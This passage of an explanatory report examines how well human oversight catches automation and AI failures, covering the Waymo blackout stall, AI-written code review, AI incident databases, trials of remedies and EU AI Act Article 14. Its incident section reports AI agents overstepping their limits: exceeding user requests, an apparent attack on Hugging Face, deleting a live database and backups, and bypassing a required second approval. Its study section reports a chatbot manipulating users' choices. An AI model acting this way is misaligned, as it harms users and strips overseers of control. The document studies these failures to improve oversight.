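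Even if requests fell back to normal after those first ten minutes, the staff would still need more than an hour to clear the backlog. Similar delays may help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

To handle the surge, the company would need 267 staff instead of 35, and nearly all the extra staff would be idle on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is more practical. Waymo's head of product management told San Francisco's supervisors that the company can now instruct the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to request help (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests. But the fleet-wide instruction removes a human check, so its safety depends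 on how often remote staff used to overrule the cars. If they rarely did, the check added delay and little protection.

The blackout was a common cause, in the sense used earlier for redundant checks, because it both disrupted the cars' driving and overloaded the people who were supposed to help them. SFCTA reports that Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge had also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline. Power failures at Waymo's own premises had already led it to start recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. A safety case that treated each car's request for help as an independent event would have missed these connected failures.

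Stopping was also a poor fallback here, because a taxi that stops in an intersection blocks any ambulance behind it, and sometimes other taxis. When the FAA stopped departures in November 2026, the aircraft on the ground were out of the way. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, points out that freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if the company's software and staff treat each vehicle separately. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

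### What Waymo's crash record adds

The stall has to be weighed against the crashes that driverless cars may prevent. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared the crashes with benchmarks for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower.

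Waymo's employees did the analysis, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator, so other researchers can check much of it. The human benchmarks are harder to establish, because police records miss some crashes and researchers have to estimate how many. The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the distance studied.

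Crash rates don't count the harms caused by stalled cars, such as the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. A rate averaged over millions of ordinary miles also doesn't show what happens on the one evening when hundreds of cars meet the same problem. Human drivers handle dark traffic signals worse than working ones, and some of them crash, but they don't all stop to wait for the same remote staff. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. San Francisco's request for emergency plans is consistent with this, because such plans would reduce a risk that the crash figures leave out.

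### Reviewing code that AI writes

Waymo's remote staff faced a surge for one evening, but people who review AI-written software may face one that lasts for months. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the company merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

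| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, although He and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI increased it by a factor of only about 1.5. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

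The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. People commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they could not keep up with the increase in the total.

The company's results did not visibly worsen. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He et al. also found that developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also counts against the assumption that less human review must quickly lead to more failures.

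But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. The measure also misses outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Reverts per developer still rose, by about 1.4 times, because there were so many more changes. For a service that customers depend on, the number of bad changes matters as well as their share. The company had eager staff and no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gain as an upper bound, not a typical result.

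Much like Waymo, the company dealt with its queue by sending fewer cases to people. At the busiest point, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish. That figure later fell, mainly because more changes skipped human review. Among changes that still received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, longer than before the rush. Skipping review is sensible if the company can tell in advance which changes don't need a person, but the study could not test whether it can.

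Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Their answers are impressions, and people with the heaviest review load may have been the most willing to respond.

Studies of open-source software disagree about how much review AI-written code gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI were closed without explicit review, and that developers with little standing in a project got theirs approved faster than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage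 points lower.

Even that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts produced it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, from only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Some of the lightly reviewed AI code therefore comes from people whose work already received little review.

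### What incident collections can count

The AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database are public databases that collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the news. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched the databases' 3,754 records and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed people who used or encountered it. They defined agents broadly, including chatbots. From these incidents they identified 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one.

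In the most common kind of incident, with 261 cases, an agent did more than the user had asked. In one, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. In 152 incidents, an error affected later actions or other people before anyone noticed it. OpenAI says it found only on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week earlier.

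In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. An agent working for the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Of those 60, 54 involved highly autonomous agents. This would be expected if people have less time to intervene when an agent completes many steps between approvals, but Wang and colleagues decline to infer how common such failures are in use.

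Incident databases don't record how often agents work without trouble, so their counts alone can't show how often agents fail. If one agent appears in ten incidents after 10 million tasks and another appears in two after 100,000, the first has five times as many incidents, but the second has 20 times as many per task. A rising count could come from worse agents, more use or more interest from journalists.

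The databases also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared records with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If the databases found incidents independently, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at about 53 (20 × 16 / 6), of which they had recorded 30. Both rely on news reports, so they probably miss the same obscure cases, which would make the true total higher. The estimate also excludes failures that a company catches and never announces.

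An entry can also make a disputed account look settled. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro inherited an engineer's access, bypassed the required second approval and took an AWS service offline for about 13 hours. They cite an AIAAIC entry and don't mention Amazon's denial that AI was the cause. Whether someone counting AI failures includes the outage therefore depends on whether they rely on the paper or on Amazon's statement.

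Incident collections are still useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen and for giving designers real cases to plan for. They would be more useful if they recorded how many actions the agent had taken since a person was last involved, whether anyone had to approve the harmful step, and whether the result could be undone. Wang and colleagues found that neither database records these details.

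Only organisations that know how much work their systems do can calculate failure rates. Amazon could count the changes its agents make, and Waymo knows how far its cars drive. California already requires driverless taxi companies to report stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports, so San Francisco can't use them to see where the cars block traffic most often or for how long.

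## Trials of remedies and the rules that rely on them

When automation fails, companies and regulators often respond by adding a warning, a training course or another required sign-off. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in experiments where they knew when the machine would be wrong. Most trials are small and short, and several important rules depend on remedies that hardly anyone has tested.

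### Meeting the machine's failures in training

The easiest remedy is to tell operators that the machine can be wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared this warning with first-hand experience of the machine's errors. They had 24 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. All the students had learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers told all of them to cross-check the aid. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

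In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and gave no alert for the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The second group had also checked the instruments more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. The training therefore helps by letting operators first experience a failure of the aid in a simulator. In a plant where the aid almost never fails, an operator might see only one real failure in a whole career.

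The training did not help students reject wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the instruments more closely when the aid was silent. Training would therefore have to include each kind of failure that operators might meet.

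*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are compatible with this, since the training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it first failed, and found that failures affected people's later behavior more than the length of that period did. None of these experiments shows how long the effect lasts, so operators who experience a planted failure may stop checking within months.

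### Unpredictable practice for pilots

Airline pilots often practise a standard set of emergencies that they know are coming. In a simulator in Delft, the Netherlands, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures. Ten knew which failure to expect and repeated it several times. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with changes in wind and timing, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

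All 20 pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect, a combination they had not practised. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway. Of the ten with predictable practice, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

The two groups did not differ on a further test with a faulty airspeed indicator, a problem neither had practised. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how thrust and speed affect control, rather than how to cope with surprise in general. The experiment supports varying the scenarios within a training session, but the pilots took the tests almost immediately after practising, so an airline would need to test its pilots months later to find out whether the benefit lasts.

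### Deciding before seeing the answer

A person who sees the machine's answer first may never form an independent one. Designers have tried to prevent this by making people stop and think, an approach called cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions.

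Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known trial with AI, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended replacements and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

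| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | AI answer delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI misled people about a meal, forcing them to pause recovered a little under half of the performance they lost. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Making people decide first was not significantly better than making them wait or click a button, so the trial supports interrupting quick acceptance of the AI's advice more than any one way of doing so.

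People did much better on the meals the AI got wrong, but their overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have done slightly worse on the meals it got right, by about five percentage points on these figures. Forcing is therefore worthwhile where following wrong advice does more damage than rejecting right advice, which is plausible for opening a circuit breaker but less so for sorting routine mail.

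Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and that people who enjoy mental effort gained the most. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, thinks doctors and judges may tolerate the extra effort better than consumers do. The online trial can't show whether this is true, because its participants were paid about $10 an hour to choose ingredients.

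A newer experiment gave less support to forcing. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as picking a hotel, while a chatbot steered them towards particular options. Without a warning, they followed the chatbot 72% of the time. A warning that users could dismiss, shown at the moment of manipulation, reduced this to 54%. When users had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the chatbot 63% of the time, which was not reliably different from either of the other results.

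The plain warning worked, although it did not make people any better at reporting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A company that adds a compulsory comment box to its approval screen therefore can't assume that the comments make people check more carefully. But the reply came after the chatbot had presented its argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of making people decide before they see any advice.

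### Explanations that can mislead

Explanations are meant to help people spot an AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment, the interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Every planted error came from a main ingredient missing from that list, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen the mistake. When participants saw the explanation immediately, they found the right ingredient in only 8% of the meals with planted errors. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

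That experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations made things worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues compared advice with and without explanations in 2021. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because an explanation can look just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

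Wrong AI advice may mislead professionals too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with heatmaps that marked the areas the AI had relied on. The investigators secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. According to the report, radiologists often followed the wrong advice, and AI can make an error more persuasive. The experiment had only six readers, and all of them went through the conditions in the same order, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how much effect heatmaps have.

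Some results are positive. In five experiments with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task. A grid tool that displayed the expected load on each line next to its limit would meet that condition, because the operator could compare the two numbers in seconds. A three-paragraph explanation of why the tool chose a switching plan would probably not make checking easy enough.

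*Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, separates explanations from transparency, which it uses to mean live information about the AI's current mode, its confidence and the reliability of its data. It cites studies in which transparency improved performance. An engineer who knows that a source is two years old has a reason to check it, even without knowing how the AI reasoned.

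### Manual practice and a second reviewer

Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on practice in 1983, and in January 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage more flying by hand when conditions allow. No controlled trial appears to have tested whether such practice preserves operators' skills over months or years. The closest experiment, which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1996, tested attention instead. Participants who took back a task from the automation for ten minutes mid-session were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards.

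The Japanese and Polish colonoscopy studies can't show how much practice is enough, because neither assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work. A plant could find out by giving half its operators a manual session each month and testing everybody on simulated faults after a year.

Adding a second reviewer is an even more popular remedy that little evidence supports. No trial seems to have tested whether a second person catches more of an AI's errors in a working control room or software team. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also reports that automation bias affects teams.

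A second reviewer adds more when they work independently of the first. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and any one reviewer would catch 40 of them. Two reviewers with independent misses would together catch 64, since the second would catch 40% of the 60 that the first missed. If the second reviewer approves whatever the first has signed, the total stays at 40. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second would help keep the reviews independent.

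### Limits on alarms

The alarm flood at Milford Haven came before the process industries had agreed on how many alarms an operator could handle. The usual targets now come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The table gives their main figures per operator, using the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

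| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in normal operation | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | About 1 in 10 minutes, or 150 a day |
| Most an operator can manage | 1 in 5 minutes | About 2 in 10 minutes, or 300 a day |
| During a disturbance | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, which should occur less than 1% of the time |

In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, each of the two operators received alarms at a rate of 125 per ten minutes, more than twelve times the flood limit. The alarm-rate targets rest on engineering judgement and experience in plants, and no trial seems to have compared accidents at plants that meet them with those at similar plants that don't. The case for the targets is still strong, because nobody can read and act on an alarm every five seconds.

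A plant can meet these targets and still have useless alarms. If a new AI tool sends an operator's station one alert every ten minutes and only 2% are right, about three of the 144 alerts each day will be real. That rate is within the targets in both documents, but the operator will soon learn to ignore the tool. A plant could also meet the targets by suppressing alarms that matter.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

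The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for "high-risk" AI. This category includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

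The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and decide not to use the system. The system must also have a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

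The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as electricity supply and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

The clause on automation bias is based on the assumption that awareness helps, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the Berlin experiment, students who knew that the aid could fail still missed its first silent failure four times out of five. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report better results from experiments in a medical setting, where stressing how often an AI was wrong was more effective than stressing how often it was right. Besides warning overseers, a provider could let them practise on the system's real failures. But Article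 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because the calculated benefit of a second reviewer holds only if the two judgements are independent.

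Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, warn against confusing this kind of oversight with a place in the decision process. They compare a person in the loop to a "gate" and a person on the loop to a "switch". A person can be assigned either role without having the ability or information to fill it. They argue that Article 14 requires the person to be prepared and able to intervene, not just to have a position from which to do so. One person may hold both roles and so have to oversee a process that includes their own approvals.

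### Guidance for industry, aviation and nuclear power

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. They advised infrastructure companies to understand AI's particular risks, adopt it only where it has a clear benefit, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a fallback. They warned that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They also said that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology.

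This guidance relies on several remedies, including manual skill, which has the least evidence from trials. Its advice on language models is more robust because it limits the damage an AI can do instead of depending on a person to notice the AI's mistakes. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies, insurers and sector regulators adopt it.

Aviation has a separate process because the AI Act does not apply its high-risk duties directly to aircraft. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with consultation open until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Approval would include human factors as well as software assurance. Manufacturers would therefore have to consider the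 pilot before certification, the stage at which Boeing made its mistaken assumptions about 737 MAX pilots.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation took a different approach in 2024, judging its existing rules flexible enough for AI. Those rules set goals rather than methods, and the company running the plant must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In September 2024 the regulator and its American and Canadian counterparts also published principles that focus on how much autonomy an AI has and how serious its failure would be. This approach can keep up with changing technology, but it assumes no particular remedy. Its value depends on whether inspectors ask for evidence that operators can catch the AI's errors or accept a statement that a human remains in charge.

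### The objection that oversight gives false comfort

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks many of these duties do harm. In a 2022 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people cannot do the checking these policies expect, because they tend to defer to the algorithm and often err when they override it. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an unreliable tool, cite the official who reviews its output as a safeguard, and blame that official for the errors.

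Michigan's unemployment agency illustrates what Green describes. It cited human review of its fraud flags, although its investigators had approved many wrong ones. The case also shows a limit to his argument, since the computer's unreviewed decisions were worse. Poor oversight may be better than none for the person accused, but it becomes dangerous when an agency treats it as a reason to use a system it would otherwise have rejected.

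Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adoption. He did not propose simply removing the human overseers. Human factors specialists ask for similar evidence. HFES recommends that developers of safety-critical AI demonstrate, with representative users in realistic conditions, that operators can detect the AI's failures and take control in time to avoid an accident. The test should allow for inattention and competing tasks. If operators fail it, the organisation learns before an accident that its safeguard does not work.

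The requirements of HFES and of Baum and Laux imply four conditions that a company can test. The overseer needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act, and needs information that does not come only from the AI. The overseer also needs the authority to stop the system without asking permission or being punished for a false alarm. Finally, stopping the system must leave the operation in a safe state.

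The FAA met these conditions when it stopped departures nationwide, since controllers noticed the failure themselves and aircraft on the ground were safe. Meeting only three of the four may achieve very little. Waymo's stalled taxis did not meet the fourth, because a car that stopped in an intersection could block an ambulance. The 737 MAX crews had full authority over the aircraft but lacked time and clear information.

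Where no person can meet the condition in time, Baum and Laux suggest that people can still set limits in advance on what the system may do. For example, an AI agent cannot delete a live database in nine seconds if it has no permission to delete it. This lets people make the judgement earlier and under less pressure, but whoever sets the permissions has to foresee the harmful action. No trial has tested the idea yet, though it resembles the safety limits that engineers already place on automatic controllers.

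### A senior engineer who approves AI-assisted changes

Amazon reportedly planned to require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, though it says it has no such rule. A rule like this adds an approval step, but whether it also provides oversight depends on the same four conditions. Suppose the engineer has two hours a day for reviews and a careful one takes 20 minutes, which is enough time for six changes. If colleagues with AI tools submit 24, the engineer can either spend five minutes on each or let 18 wait. A company that judges the engineer by how quickly the queue moves is in effect choosing five-minute reviews.

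The engineer can't tell from the code alone that the AI used an out-of-date page. The approval screen would have to show the AI's sources and when they were last updated, the systems the change can affect, and the tests it has passed. Before opening the change, the engineer could also write down which parts of the system it should affect, then compare that list with the parts it does affect. This applies the idea of deciding first, although nobody seems to have tested it on software reviews.

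Authority means that the engineer can reject a change, even on launch day, and have that decision stand. Before release, the fallback is usually good because the old version keeps running. After release, it depends on the change. A new price display may take a minute to reverse, but a deleted database may be unrecoverable without a separate backup. Irreversible changes therefore need stricter limits than an engineer's approval, such as permissions that neither the agent nor the engineer can exceed alone.

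The company can test the whole arrangement by planting known faults. It might add 50 faulty changes to 5,000 ordinary ones over several months, with a block that keeps the faulty ones from reaching customers. If reviewers reject 45 of the 50, their true detection rate is very probably between 78% and 97%. If they reject only 20, their signature is a weak safeguard, and the company can reduce the queue or restrict the agent before a real fault gets through. The planted faults have to be realistic and rare, because reviewers who expect one every morning will check more carefully than usual.

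Such a test would also make blame fairer, because a company that knows its reviewers catch 40% of faults can hardly blame the next missed fault on one engineer's negligence. HFES considers it inappropriate to hold users accountable for an AI whose limits they often can't know, and wants developers to be liable for its performance.

The table sets each remedy against its evidence and the rules that depend on it.

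| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Rules and guidance that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the machine's failures in training | Small laboratory trials; far fewer missed faults at first, no improvement on wrong advice | Article 14 and HFES need trained overseers but do not specify this method |
| Unpredictable simulator scenarios | One small trial with a large immediate effect; no long-term test | None of the AI rules described here |
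| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Moderate for simple online tasks; uncertain for professionals | None |
| Warnings about AI error | Mixed; better when they appear at the moment of need | Article 14's clause on automation bias; HFES on alerts |
| Explanations | Mixed, and sometimes harmful; better when they make checking easy | Article 14 on interpreting output; HFES |
| Periodic manual operation | No controlled trial of long-term skill | FAA advice to airlines; CISA and partners on manual skills |
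| A second human reviewer | No workplace trial with AI; no benefit in one laboratory experiment | Article 14 for remote biometric identification; company sign-off rules |
| Fewer alarms | Strong engineering case; no comparison of accident rates | EEMUA 191; ISA-18.2 |
| Power to stop, with a safe fallback | Supported by incidents, not by trials | Article 14; CISA and partners; HFES |
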